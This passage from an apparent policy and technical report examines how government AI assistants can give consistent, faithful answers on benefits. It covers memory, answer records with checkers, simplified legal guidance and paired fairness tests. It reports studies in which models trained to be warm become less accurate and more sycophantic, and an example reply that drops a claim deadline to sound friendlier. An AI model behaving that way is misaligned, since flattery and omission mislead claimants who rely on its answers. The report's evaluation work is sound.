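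People use GOV.UK Chat through the GOV.UK app, signing in with One Login, the government's sign-in service. GDS's privacy notice for the October 2025 test described a code, used when people sign in, that groups their chats into a history and helps GDS analyse how they use the service. Clearing the history removed it from the user's device, but GDS kept the data on its servers for 12 months. Which? reports that since the public launch, users can look back at their conversations for 90 days, while the logs remain for 12 months.

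Freelance Informer warned self-employed readers that the service links their searches directly to their identity. That is fair about the account, since GDS holds the email address behind it. But according to the test notice, Chat can't access personal data that people give to other government services, such as in a passport application. The *GOV.UK app privacy notice* adds that One Login only gives access to the app and can't be used to prove someone's identity there. The topics people choose for their home screen stay on the phone, where GDS can't view them. On this evidence, Chat could have access to what Tom typed last week, but not to the tax office's record of his earnings.

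America.gov started much closer to the strictest option. At launch it required no sign-in, kept no chat history and used only approximate location, according to Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*. The AI tools behind Singapore's chat.gov.sg don't keep chat history either, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*. If a citizen complains about a wrong answer, though, an office with no record of the chat can't check what the assistant told her.

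The American design is about to change. An executive order directs the General Services Administration, which houses America.gov, to connect the site to Login.gov, the federal sign-in service. FedScoop reports that the planned passport service should reach the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027. Biometric Update expects a phase in early 2027 that lets people apply for and track federal benefits on the site.

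The order leaves each agency in control of its own records, and Login.gov gives every agency a different identifier for the same person, which makes it harder to combine the agencies' files. But Biometric Update also found that Login.gov had begun placing a random identifier in visitors' browsers, even before they signed in, for an experiment with page design. The identifier is set to last 20 years, and Login.gov attaches it to its usage statistics. It belongs to the sign-in service, and nothing suggests that the chatbot uses it to answer questions.

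Sign-in matters more for the determination. As long as America.gov doesn't identify users or save chats, there are no earlier conversations to misuse. Once people sign in, its operators could add a user's history to the prompt at any time, and consistent determinations will depend on how they build the prompts.

### Records and remarks

If Tom signs in and agrees, the assistant could also fetch his household's income from the tax office, which would be better than relying on memory. The record would include the amount, the period, the definition of income and the name of the body responsible for it, and Tom could ask that body to correct a mistake. The remembered phrase "on about 24,000" gives only a rough amount, and a model may have shortened even that when it condensed the chat into a profile.

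Using records is also fairer between parents than using memory. The assistant's memory holds more about people who chat more, whereas Ines and Tom may both have a tax record however much they have talked to it. But a record must still match what the rule requires. Robodebt, for example, used tax office figures for the wrong period. Tom should therefore see the figure and its period before the program uses them.

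Malaysia's MyGOV app shows the value of records and their limits. In *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, Wong (2026) describes testing the app's chatbot in August 2026, a year after the government switched off an earlier version for giving false answers. The app requests permission to use the person's identity card number for checks with the relevant agencies, with a promise not to store the information. The chatbot then looked up Wong's traffic summonses, his passport's expiry date and a list of unclaimed money without sending him to other sites.

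The chatbot did worse on public rules. When Wong asked about renewing the new ten-year passport, it replied that Malaysian passports are valid for only five years. It also told him that the government's BUDI fuel subsidy does not cover diesel, although a scheme called BUDI Diesel existed. In other cases, such as the fee for renewing a driving licence, it replied that it lacked the information and directed him to the right agency.

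This was one journalist's trial of a test version, so it doesn't give an error rate. The pattern is easy to explain, though, because a passport record shows when one person's passport expires but not which passports the government now offers. Records can supply the legally relevant facts *f*, but the rule has to come from an up-to-date official source. A correct personal detail might make a wrong rule more convincing, because it shows that the assistant has identified the user.

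### Leaving the choice to the model

Researchers have also tried to make memory safer while leaving it in the prompt. Sun and colleagues, whose work on false answers caused by a user's history introduced the internal shift *v*, developed a method called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS). It works in three steps:

1. Find the layer of the model where the history most changes the probability of known correct answers.
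2. Train a detector on the model's internal state at that layer. It gives a score *p* between 0 and 1 for the risk that the history is distorting a fact.
3. Adjust the state while the model is answering.

The "hard" version subtracts *v* whenever *p* reaches a set threshold, which restores the state the model would have had at that layer without the history. The "soft" version moves the state by γ(*p* − 0.5) along a line between the model's average states on personal questions and on public facts, where γ sets the strength. Scores above 0.5 move the state towards the public-facts average, and scores below 0.5 move it towards the personal one. This never removes the history's effect completely. The "mixed" version uses soft correction below the threshold and hard correction above it.

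With Llama 3.1 8B and one way of supplying a profile, the results were:

| Correction | Public facts answered correctly | Questions about the user answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 47.2% |
| Hard | 80.8% | 37.6% |
| Soft | 20.8% | 48.4% |
| Mixed | 75.2% | 46.4% |

Across the twelve combinations of model and history, the mixed version lowered scores on questions about the user by at most 3.6 points. It also kept factual accuracy roughly steady as the researchers added history to the prompt. In the experiment with model "pupils", it raised the accuracy of pupils with personalised teachers by 7.0% on average, recovering much of the earlier loss.

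These are large gains, but the benchmark keeps public facts and personal questions separate. "Would I get the grant?" is about both a public rule and a particular person, so a detector trained to tell the two kinds apart may not handle it well. FPPS also needs access to the model's internal state, which operators who rent a closed model, as GDS does with Claude, don't normally have. And to calculate *v*, the software has to process the question without the history. An office that already knows that old chats should not affect a determination can use the answer from that run.

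Feng and colleagues' RP-Reasoner instead selects memories by working out what the user probably meant. For each way the user might have intended a preference to be used, a model writes the request that someone with that intention would have typed. It ranks the intentions by how closely these requests match the real one, then ranks them again by how plausible they are given the stored preferences. The method chooses the intention with the lowest sum of the two ranks.

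On RPEval, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24.0% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best of the simpler prompts. The researchers report that it also resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a large commercial assistant. By the stricter measure of handling every preference correctly, it succeeded in 73.4% of those cases. A plain prompt succeeded in 48.2% of them, and adding a reminder to judge whether memories apply lowered that to 12.6%.

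Getting about a quarter of hard cases wrong may be tolerable for music but would not be for a grant. RP-Reasoner also breaks ties at random. If "ignore" ranks first on wording and second on plausibility, while "support" ranks second on wording and first on plausibility, both total 3, so it could use Tom's memory today and ignore it tomorrow.

RP-Reasoner also has the wrong aim for a determination, because it is designed to infer what the user wants, whereas the grant regulation fixes which facts count regardless of what Tom had in mind. The method would fit better in rendering, where it could infer whether his preference for short replies applies to a question about deadlines. He would still get 400 after a wrong inference, provided that the rendering step left the answer intact.

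## Adapting wording, format and language without changing the answer

Because user context may affect the rendering step, the operator needs a way to confirm that only the presentation has changed. One way is to store the answer as a record with separate fields, have a model or template word it for the reader, and then have a checker extract the same fields from the finished text and compare them with the record.

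### The answer record

If Tom, with the same income of 22,000, asks about the grant on 29 January, 40 days after the birth, his record would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Grant payable |
| Status | Estimate |
| Amount | 400 a year |
| Condition | The amount assumes a household income of 22,000 before tax |
| Deadline | 20 March, 90 days after the birth |
| Exception | The office accepts later claims only for good cause |
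| Source | Grant regulation, version for births up to 31 December |

The eligibility trace lists every test the program ran, but the record holds only what must appear in the reply to the parent. Someone in the office has to decide, once for each scheme, which fields every reply needs. A lawyer should review that choice, because no later step can restore an exception that the record leaves out.

### Two faithful replies and one that misleads

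A brief rendering of the record might read:

> The new-parent grant is an estimated 400 a year for a household income of 22,000 before tax. The deadline to claim is 20 March, 90 days after the birth. The office accepts later claims only for good cause. The source is the grant regulation for births up to 31 December.

In simple, warm language it might read:

> Congratulations on your new baby! You could get 400 a year from the new-parent grant. We worked this out from the 22,000 you said your household earned last year, before tax. You have until 20 March, 90 days after the birth, to claim. After that, the office can only accept your claim if you had a good reason for being late (the rules call this "good cause"). This is an estimate, and the office will check your details before it decides. You can read the full rule in the grant regulation for babies born up to 31 December.

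Now suppose the model tries to make the warm version less daunting:

> Congratulations on your new baby! You could get 400 a year from the new-parent grant. We estimated this from the 22,000 you said your household earned last year before tax, and the office will check your details before it decides. You can claim online, and the form takes about ten minutes. The full rule is in the grant regulation for babies born up to 31 December.

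Every sentence in this last version is true (assuming the form is that quick), and it is probably the nicest of the three to read. But a parent who puts the form aside until April will miss the deadline and, unless she has good cause, lose 400 a year.

### How the checker catches it

Write *a* for the record, R for the rendering step and X for the step that extracts fields from a text. The checker tests whether, for whatever user context *u* went into the rendering,

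X(R(*a*, *u*)) = *a*.

It could work like this:

1. **Extract.** A second language model receives the reply and an empty form. It doesn't receive the record, because a model that had "20 March" in front of it might enter the date whether or not the reply mentioned it.
2. **Compare.** Ordinary code compares the amounts and dates exactly. Each exception has a fixed label, so the short and long sentences about good cause both count as the late-claim exception.
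3. **Look for additions.** A reply also fails if it makes a claim that the record doesn't support, such as "most late claims succeed".
4. **Repair.** After a failure the model tries once more. If that fails too, the system sends a fixed template.

For the misleading reply, the deadline and exception fields come back empty, and the reply never reaches Tom.

The checker will also make mistakes. If the writing model drops a field in 2% of replies and the checker misses 5% of those omissions, one reply in 1,000 goes out incomplete. This assumes the two errors are unrelated. They may not be if the same model does both jobs, because it might treat a vague phrase like "claim soon" as a deadline both when writing and when checking.

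Grading the tone at the same time adds another risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge. Some of the judge's rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, while paired rubrics played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasised rubrics had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the paired ones. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it. Still, an operator should score tone separately, so that kind wording can't offset a missing date in the score.

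### Templates, quotations and free text

There are several ways to word the record, which differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Method | What it allows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | An official can approve every sentence in advance | They can't explain a point the parent didn't follow, and a mistake reaches everyone |
| Quoted rule text with a generated explanation | Anyone can compare the explanation with the rule | People may read only the explanation |
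| Free generation under checks | Any tone, reading level or layout | The checker may miss a bad reply or block a good one |

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adopted prewritten answers for consistency. Its telephone staff used to consult printed publications and sometimes gave callers conflicting answers (Blank and Osofsky, 2023). In 2008 the IRS gave them a program that supplied the questions to ask and the answer to read out. The IRS concluded that the answers became more consistent, more accurate and quicker. It released a public version, the Interactive Tax Assistant, in 2010.

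The office can adapt templates to the reader by writing several versions of each, but the number of versions grows fast. With three outcomes, three reading levels and five languages, the new-parent grant alone would need 45 texts, and officials would have to revise all of them whenever the late-claim rule changed.

Quoting the rule beside the explanation lets a parent check a date she doubts. It helps less with a deadline she has never heard of, since she has no reason to look for one. GOV.UK Chat uses a looser version of this method, placing links under the words "check this answer". *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some test users thought they could spot any inaccuracy, while others thought answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. After the designers rewrote the introductory messages, just under 80% of participants understood that Chat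 could get things wrong.

Free generation suits readers best, but checks can block a reply. When Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, it refused repeatedly, and on the third attempt it displayed a message that the response hadn't met its content guidelines. Refusing may have been right because the question sought advice. But if Tom's version fails a check and Ines's passes, only Ines gets an answer, so the checker's last step should send a template instead of an apology.

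For a benefits office, a mixture of fixed and generated text looks safest. Fixed sentences would give the amount, deadline and exceptions, and the model would write the text around them. The checker would then only have to confirm that the fixed sentences were intact and that the rest added no claims.

### Order, emphasis and encouragement

A reply can contain every field and still mislead someone. In *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, Cauble (2026) tested how people understand official explanations of US tax law. The 2,191 adults in her analysis each read about one of four invented taxpayers. A third of the groups saw wording from an IRS publication, another third saw answers from the Interactive Tax Assistant, and the rest read an imagined call to the helpline.

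Across the twelve groups, between 29% and 95% of people read the guidance in a way that was, or might be, inconsistent with the law. Between 53% and 75% of these people were very or extremely confident in their reading, compared with 53% to 76% of those who read it correctly, so a reader's confidence is no sign of understanding. Cauble chose passages that looked open to misreading, so error rates would presumably be lower for guidance in general. She doesn't argue that the guidance does more harm than good.

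In one of Cauble's examples, Mindy wins a refrigerator in a raffle and has the organisers send it to a friend. She owes tax on its value, because directing a prize to someone else counts as receiving it. The IRS publication states that prizes are taxable and then that readers needn't include a prize they "refuse to accept", and Mindy may well think she refused hers. The Interactive Tax Assistant gives her the same information but opens with "The prize or award is taxable" and mentions refusal later. That order helps Mindy, but it would hurt someone who really had turned a prize down and who might stop reading after the first line. Her results generally fit this pattern.

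An assistant that knows the person's facts can avoid this trade-off. If Tom is on day 40, it should put his deadline before the exception, and if he is on day 120, it should put the exception first. The day is legally relevant, so the assistant may use it to set the order for everyone on that day. It must not make Tom scroll to find the deadline because he prefers short replies.

*Omission* is the easiest of these problems to define, if the record is complete. Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income and got a fair account of the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the reporting limits. The answer left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, and that new digital reporting rules had begun in April 2026 for those earning over £50,000. Chat explained the digital rules in detail when Which? then asked about them by name, but a landlord who had never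 heard of them wouldn't have known to ask.

*Hedging* is harder to check. One of the two faithful replies above gives an "estimated 400 a year", while the other tells the parent she "could get" 400. The checker would pass both, but "could get" may sound unlikely to a parent whom another office has turned down. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat hedging as one way a model can agree without openly doing so, and it can discourage people just as subtly. The office can avoid this by using one fixed phrase for each status. Every estimate might use "you would get 400 a year if the office confirms these figures", whatever the tone of the sentences around it.

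*Encouragement* to apply can do a lot of good, because a parent who assumes she will fail may never claim. But "it's well worth applying" means something different on day 40, when the grant is payable, than on day 120, when an official still has to judge the reason for the delay. It would also be unfair if the model wrote it only for people who sounded hopeful. The assistant should therefore tie the sentence to the outcome and show it to everyone with that outcome.

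A workable test for all of these is whether a change would make a sensible reader act differently, by claiming, waiting or giving up. If it would, the change belongs in the record and the model shouldn't make it alone. Cauble's survey suggests that nobody can apply this test reliably by judgement alone. Experts would probably have predicted some of the respondents' misreadings of the guidance, but might not have predicted others. She recommends having non-experts review guidance as well.

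### Simplexity

A checker compares the reply with the record, so it can't detect when the record itself oversimplifies the law. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) named this problem, which occurs when a government explains the law clearly and simply without pointing out the underlying complexity or changing the law to remove it. In a book chapter of the same title, Blank and Osofsky (2025) argue that automated legal guidance inherently relies on simplexity, because agencies have to put complicated law into simple terms.

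Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, lists ways that IRS publications depart from the law they explain. They present disputed law as settled, add the agency's own gloss, or leave out exceptions. To illustrate the gloss, she imagines a pizza shop owner who spends $6,000 on plumbing after a flood, twice the usual annual bill. The owner can't deduct the cost if it counts as an "improvement". An IRS publication describes improvements as "generally major expenditures", so the owner may give up the deduction. That test isn't in the regulations, whose examples suggest that the cost may be deductible.

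Blank and Osofsky found similar problems in automated tools:

- **Disputed law.** A car salesman asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. After a few yes-or-no questions, it tells him that he can. Courts have decided such cases both ways, and the IRS has often challenged the deduction.
- **A missing exception.** A swimmer's parents ask whether her university scholarship is taxable. The tool asks whether it is payment for services, and they answer yes because she has to compete. It replies that the scholarship is taxable. An IRS ruling exempts athletic scholarships that the university wouldn't cancel if the student became unable to take part, but the tool never asks about those terms.
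- **Too narrow an answer.** A permanent resident asks Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, whether she can leave the country for eight months to care for a relative. Emma replies that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months can break the continuous residence she needs for citizenship. The warning is several clicks away.

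Emma's answer is the hardest of these examples for the record-and-checker design to handle. It addresses the woman's question, and a record about permanent residence could be complete without mentioning citizenship. The same problem would arise with the grant if claiming it reduced another benefit. A record therefore needs a field for serious knock-on effects, and only someone who knows the related rules can fill it in.

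These are individual examples, as Blank and Osofsky stress, and do not establish an error rate. Their ten interviews with federal officials in 2021 suggest why such answers persist. Some agencies put ease of use first because they believed people had little ability or inclination to read complex material. They collected feedback about usability, with little attention to how well the answers matched the law.

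Other legal scholars mostly agree about the problem but disagree about how to fix it. Zelenak (2017), in *The Uses and Abuses of Simplexity*, agrees that some simplexity is unavoidable when an agency explains immensely complex law to general readers. Wallace, in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government “Slop”*, used to think that simpler tax law and a better-funded IRS would largely solve the problem, but has lost hope of getting either soon. He would now have IRS staff use generative AI to answer people's questions. He also discusses a chronically ill taxpayer who asks about the cost of an in-home health aide. The Interactive Tax Assistant tells her that household help isn't deductible. That is wrong in her case, though it is right for nearly everyone else.

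Lawsky, in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, points out that the existing tools essentially deliver guidance the agency has already written, which may explain why officials are so sure the answers are accurate. She is more worried about tone, because the more conversational the reply, the more likely people are to believe they have received personal advice, even when they know they are using a computer. She also suspects that the tension between pleasing users and informing them fully may be impossible to resolve.

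That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a grant with one deadline and one exception, because a warm reply has room for both. It is more plausible for the business degree, where an honest answer has to say that the courts disagree. In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2021) consider adding warnings and links to the formal law, and Osofsky suggests that the IRS "red-flag" its own simplifications. An answer record could include this flag as a required field, so that the warning reached Tom as well as Ines. This matters because people without advisers are more likely to follow a simplification that costs them money, which people with good advisers can already ignore.

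### What happens when models learn to sound warm

Changing a model's tone can change its answers, even though tone looks like pure presentation. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

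The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, which doesn't match the abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points. The rise was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest in general knowledge, at 4.9. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief. A tired parent does both when they write "I'm struggling, and I think I've got 120 days to claim".

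Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. Warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, apart from a drop in knowledge for Llama-8b. The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the training process alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.

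Simply instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for one model when the user's message contained a false belief. An operator who puts "be friendly and reassuring" in the instructions of the model that works out the answer takes some of this risk for no benefit, since the rendering step can add the friendliness later.

The experiment doesn't test rendering itself, because the warm models had to find the answer and choose the tone together. But the researchers used something very like rendering to make their training data. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the prompt, which instructed GPT-4o to preserve all factual details and core content while offering reassurance and validating the user's feelings. The researchers compared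 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faultless, the overall failure rate could still be nearly 6%, which might be good enough for training data but is far too high for telling parents about deadlines.

All five models are now old, and warmth may affect accuracy less in newer ones. The finding still supports determining the answer before adapting its wording, because a rendering model that is given "20 March" isn't used to judge whether correcting a sad parent would be unkind.

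### Plain language and other languages

Simpler wording helps people. Cauble cites a 1984 study in which accounting students answered more questions correctly, and faster, when they read an explanation of a tax provision instead of the provision itself. But the usual measures of simplicity count features such as word and sentence length, so they don't detect what the writer left out. By one such measure, the IRS passages in Cauble's survey ranged from about a seventh-grade reading level to the end of high school, and many people still misunderstood them. The misleading reply about the grant would probably score better than the faithful one, because it omits the long sentence about good cause.

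Simplifying a single term can also change what a rule covers. "A good reason for being late" is easier to read than "good cause", but an official may interpret the legal term more narrowly than a parent interprets the everyday one, so the warm reply gives both. "What you earn" is a worse substitute for "gross household income" because it leaves out the partner's pay and doesn't distinguish gross from take-home pay. An office could keep a list of approved plain equivalents and have the checker reject any others.

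Translation raises the same difficulty, and the office may not notice it because its staff can't always read the result. GOV.UK Chat doesn't offer translation. According to Which?, the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate, and says that inaccurate ones would damage the tool's reliability. This keeps unchecked text off the official service, but a parent can still paste the English answer into a general translation tool, where nobody checks whether the translation keeps the exception.

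Human translations go wrong too, partly because offices forget to update them. Cauble describes a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of how the IRS handled a major change in tax law. The auditors found outdated and inaccurate information about who must file a tax return on the non-English parts of the IRS website. People reading those pages could see a different rule from the one shown to English readers with the same income.

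An answer record would reduce that risk, since every language would draw on the same current fields. Only the format of the amount and the date would need to change, and qualified translators could approve the sentences for the deadline and the late-claim exception in advance. The model would then translate only the greeting and the explanation. For a language without approved sentences, the assistant could show its own translation beside the original and mark it as unchecked. A checker that extracts the fields from the Polish text would detect a missing deadline, but it might well accept a Polish phrase for "good cause" that covers only illness.

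## Testing whether different users get the same answer

The checker compares one reply with one record, so it can't show whether the whole assistant treats Ines and Tom alike. Each reply may match a record that an earlier step got wrong. To test for equal treatment, the office has to ask the assistant the same question once as Ines and once as Tom, then compare the answers.

### A paired test

The office starts with a case that fixes the question *q* and the legally relevant facts *f*. For example, a parent with a gross household income of 22,000 and a baby born on 20 December asks on 29 January whether she would get the grant. The test then has four steps:

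1. **Build two user contexts.** One has Ines's profile, her chats about company accounts and her long sentences. The other has Tom's profile, his old complaint and his fragments. Both state the same facts.
2. **Ask.** Test software sends both versions to the complete system at about the same time.
3. **Extract the substance.** A model that doesn't know whose reply it is reading fills in a blank form with the outcome, amount, deadline, conditions and exceptions.
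4. **Compare.** Ordinary code records a disagreement if any field differs. A refusal is an outcome too, so the pair disagrees if Ines is told 400 and Tom is told nothing.

The disagreement rate is the share of pairs that disagree. The contexts should include real chats from volunteers as well as invented ones, because Jain and colleagues found that real chat histories made several models more sycophantic.

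Ines and Tom differ in so many ways that if they get different answers, it's hard to tell why. A second round of tests can therefore change one thing at a time, such as the profile but not the spelling. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses this design for online platforms. It starts from eleven invented people and changes only the location, age or gender of each. A benefits office couldn't copy that list of attributes, because the rule often depends on age and location. It has to check every attribute against the regulation before treating it as user context.

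For the extraction step, the office can borrow a method from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which contains 22,066 pairs of questions and answers built from GOV.UK pages. The benchmark's software splits a model's reply into single facts and checks each one against the facts in the expected answer. Human reviewers found that it usually listed two or three more facts than they did, but rarely listed the same fact twice.

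The benchmark's score counts how many claims in the reply the expected answer supports, up to the number of facts expected. Two correct claims about the amount could therefore make up for a missing exception. Comparing named fields avoids this problem. The benchmark also pairs each question with only one invented user, so the high variance it reports is between questions, not between users asking the same question.

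Another option is to have a model judge whether two replies differ in substance. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for such a judge, which compares a reply with one written after the user's identity markers have been removed. The judge must ignore wording, tone, warmth, length and level of detail. It must also not try to decide whether a difference is random, which is sensible because that requires statistics over many comparisons. Ignoring the level of detail is riskier for a benefits office, where a reply that leaves out an exception can look like a shorter explanation of the same rule.

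Tests that use conversations should also control for length. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) compared 18,186 chatbot conversations in which the simulated user had a persona with conversations on the same questions in which the user was neutral. The persona conversations scored 1.9 percentage points higher on average, mostly because they were longer. Neutral users stopped after the first reply 60% of the time and persona users only 7% of the time, so the chatbot had more chances to cover each point with persona users. If the simulated Ines asks three follow-up questions and the simulated Tom asks none, a paired test will measure the effect of the extra questions as well as the consistency of the answers. The office should give both the same number of turns and record what the assistant tells each of them in its first reply.

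### When the answer should change

An assistant that told everyone to ring the office would pass the paired test perfectly. The reverse test catches it by keeping the user context fixed and changing a legally relevant fact:

| Change to Tom's case | Correct change in the answer |
|---|---|
| Income rises from 22,000 to 23,000 | The amount falls from 400 to 300 |
| He asks on day 120 instead of day 40 | An official must judge whether he had good cause |
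| The baby was born on 2 January instead of 20 December | The higher threshold applies, so the amount rises to 500 |
| Income rises from 12,000 to 19,000 | The amount stays at 600 |

The last row is there because some changes in relevant facts shouldn't alter the amount. The expected answers have to come from worked examples approved by someone who knows the rule. Cases on either side of a boundary, such as days 90 and 91, are the most useful because a small mistake there changes the outcome.

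The closest published paired test concerns health advice, not government rules. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put four questions about giving up smoking to six models. They asked each question as twelve invented users, who introduced themselves in a line or two as, for example, a 16-year-old school student or a 40-year-old lung specialist. They ran every combination five times with a special system prompt and five times without it, and collected 2,880 replies.

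That prompt set a "factual floor", a list of core medical facts that every user should receive when relevant. The models could still adapt their tone, vocabulary and examples. This is close to separating the substantive answer from its presentation, although it relies on an instruction instead of separate steps. The table shows the gap between age groups in the share of replies that named a prescription drug, and how the prompt changed the number of facts, out of seven, that replies mentioned.

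| Model | Gap between age groups without the prompt (points) | Gap with the prompt (points) | Change in facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 7 | +0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 2 | +1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 2 | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 10 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 5 | +1.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 45 | 10 | −0.61 |

Without the prompt, every model was least likely to name the drugs to teenagers. Experts also did worse than novices with five of the six models. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts only 2.74, perhaps because it left out basics that experts would be expected to know. An assistant could leave out basics for Ines for the same reason after months of questions about company accounts.

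The office shouldn't look at disagreement alone, because answers can become more consistent while omitting required information more often. Grok's answers became more alike across ages, but they also shrank to less than half their length and mentioned health risks less often, even though the prompt required them to mention those risks.

The age gap is partly justified, because US guidance doesn't recommend these drugs for minors. But the reason is a lack of evidence, and a reply can name a drug while explaining why it isn't the usual choice at 16. Pregnancy is a clearer case for the reverse test, since the guidance doesn't recommend the drugs during pregnancy either. Without the prompt, the models named prescription drugs in 62% to 90% of replies about pregnancy, much as they did for other users. With the prompt, they either left out the names or warned against the drugs.

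Yousefi and colleagues scored the replies by matching words, so the scores can't distinguish a recommendation from a warning. They read replies by hand to find out what the models were doing under the prompt. The twelve users also differed in several ways at once, including occupation and smoking history, so the gaps can't be attributed to age or expertise alone. A benefits office that repeats this test should score meaning rather than words and change one attribute at a time.

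### Separating the user from chance

Even two identical requests from Tom may produce different answers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychological testing. *Sampling stability* is how little a model's choices vary when it receives the same prompt again. *Perturbation stability* is how little they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. A paired test needs to measure both, because Ines and Tom could get different answers by chance as well as because of who they are.

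Suppose the office runs 1,000 pairs with one reply to Ines and one to Tom, and 70 of them disagree. It also runs 1,000 pairs in which the same user asks twice, half of them for Ines and half for Tom, and 40 disagree. Then:

7% across users − 4% across repeats = 3 percentage points.

The 3 points are the office's estimate of the extra disagreement that user context causes. Parents still face the whole 7%, since a wrong amount costs Tom just as much when chance causes it. The office can use the subtraction to decide where to look for a fix. Removing old chats from the prompt might eliminate the 3 points but would probably leave most of the other 4.

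Subtraction can also make a large difference between users look small. Let *s* be Ines's chance of a right answer and *t* be Tom's, and assume for simplicity that there is only one possible wrong answer. If the replies are independent, then:

- disagreement across users = *s*(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *s*)
- average disagreement across repeats = *s*(1 − *s*) + *t*(1 − *t*)
- difference = (*s* − *t*)²

If Ines always gets the right answer and Tom gets it 90% of the time, their answers differ in 10% of pairs. Ines's answers never differ between repeats, and Tom's differ in 18% of repeats, an average of 9%. Subtracting that 9% from the 10% leaves 1 point, although Tom's accuracy is 10 points lower. The office should therefore publish each group's accuracy next to the difference. It also needs repeats for both users, because subtracting Tom's 18% alone would give minus 8 points.

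The 3 points in the worked example could come from a context that reverses the answer every time on 3% of the questions and has no effect on the rest, or from smaller shifts on many more questions. Looking at the results for each question would show which.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

An assistant's accuracy does not determine how consistently it answers different users. If two parents ask the same questions and the assistant is right 90% of the time for each, the share of questions on which exactly one parent gets a wrong answer depends on how the errors overlap. It is 0% if the assistant gets the same questions wrong for both, 18% if the errors are independent (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and 20% if the errors never fall on the same question. GOV.UK Chat's reported 90% accuracy is compatible with all three cases.

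Two wrong answers can also differ. If errors are independent, both parents get wrong answers in 1% of pairs, and one might be told 0 while the other is told 600. The comparison of fields would count that as another disagreement.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, including web research and simulated airline customer service. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed at a task, their score for consistency is

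(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 2 × [2*p*(1 − *p*)].

The expression in square brackets is the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails. At a 90% success rate, this chance is 18%, so the score is 0.64. A task gets the maximum score of 1 whether the model always completes it or always fails it.

Consistency was low across all the models, including recent ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and many models were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. Upgrading to a more accurate model may therefore not make an agency's assistant more consistent. However, the tasks were long, and a short question about a grant gives a model fewer chances to vary. The score also records only success or failure, so it treats two different wrong answers as consistent.

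### How many pairs are enough

If the true disagreement rate is *d*, the chance of seeing no disagreements in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With 300 pairs, that chance is 5% when *d* is about 1%. An office that finds no disagreements in 300 pairs can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't report a rate of zero. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs with no disagreements.

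Estimating a difference between two rates requires even more data. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the 3-point difference in the worked example has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. With 300 of each, the margin is about 3.6 points, so the office couldn't rule out that user context had no effect.

The comparisons also have to be independent. If the office combines 10 questions with 30 pairs of profiles, it gets 300 comparisons, but a single badly written page could affect all 30 comparisons for one question. Adding questions is usually more informative than adding profiles, and the questions should cover all the schemes that people ask about.

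### Why the same prompt can give different replies

Most of the chance variation comes from the partly random choice of each token. A setting called *temperature* controls how random that choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

Even when a model is set to always pick the most probable token, it often gives different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the main cause to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it adds, the order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding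 the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight difference like this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

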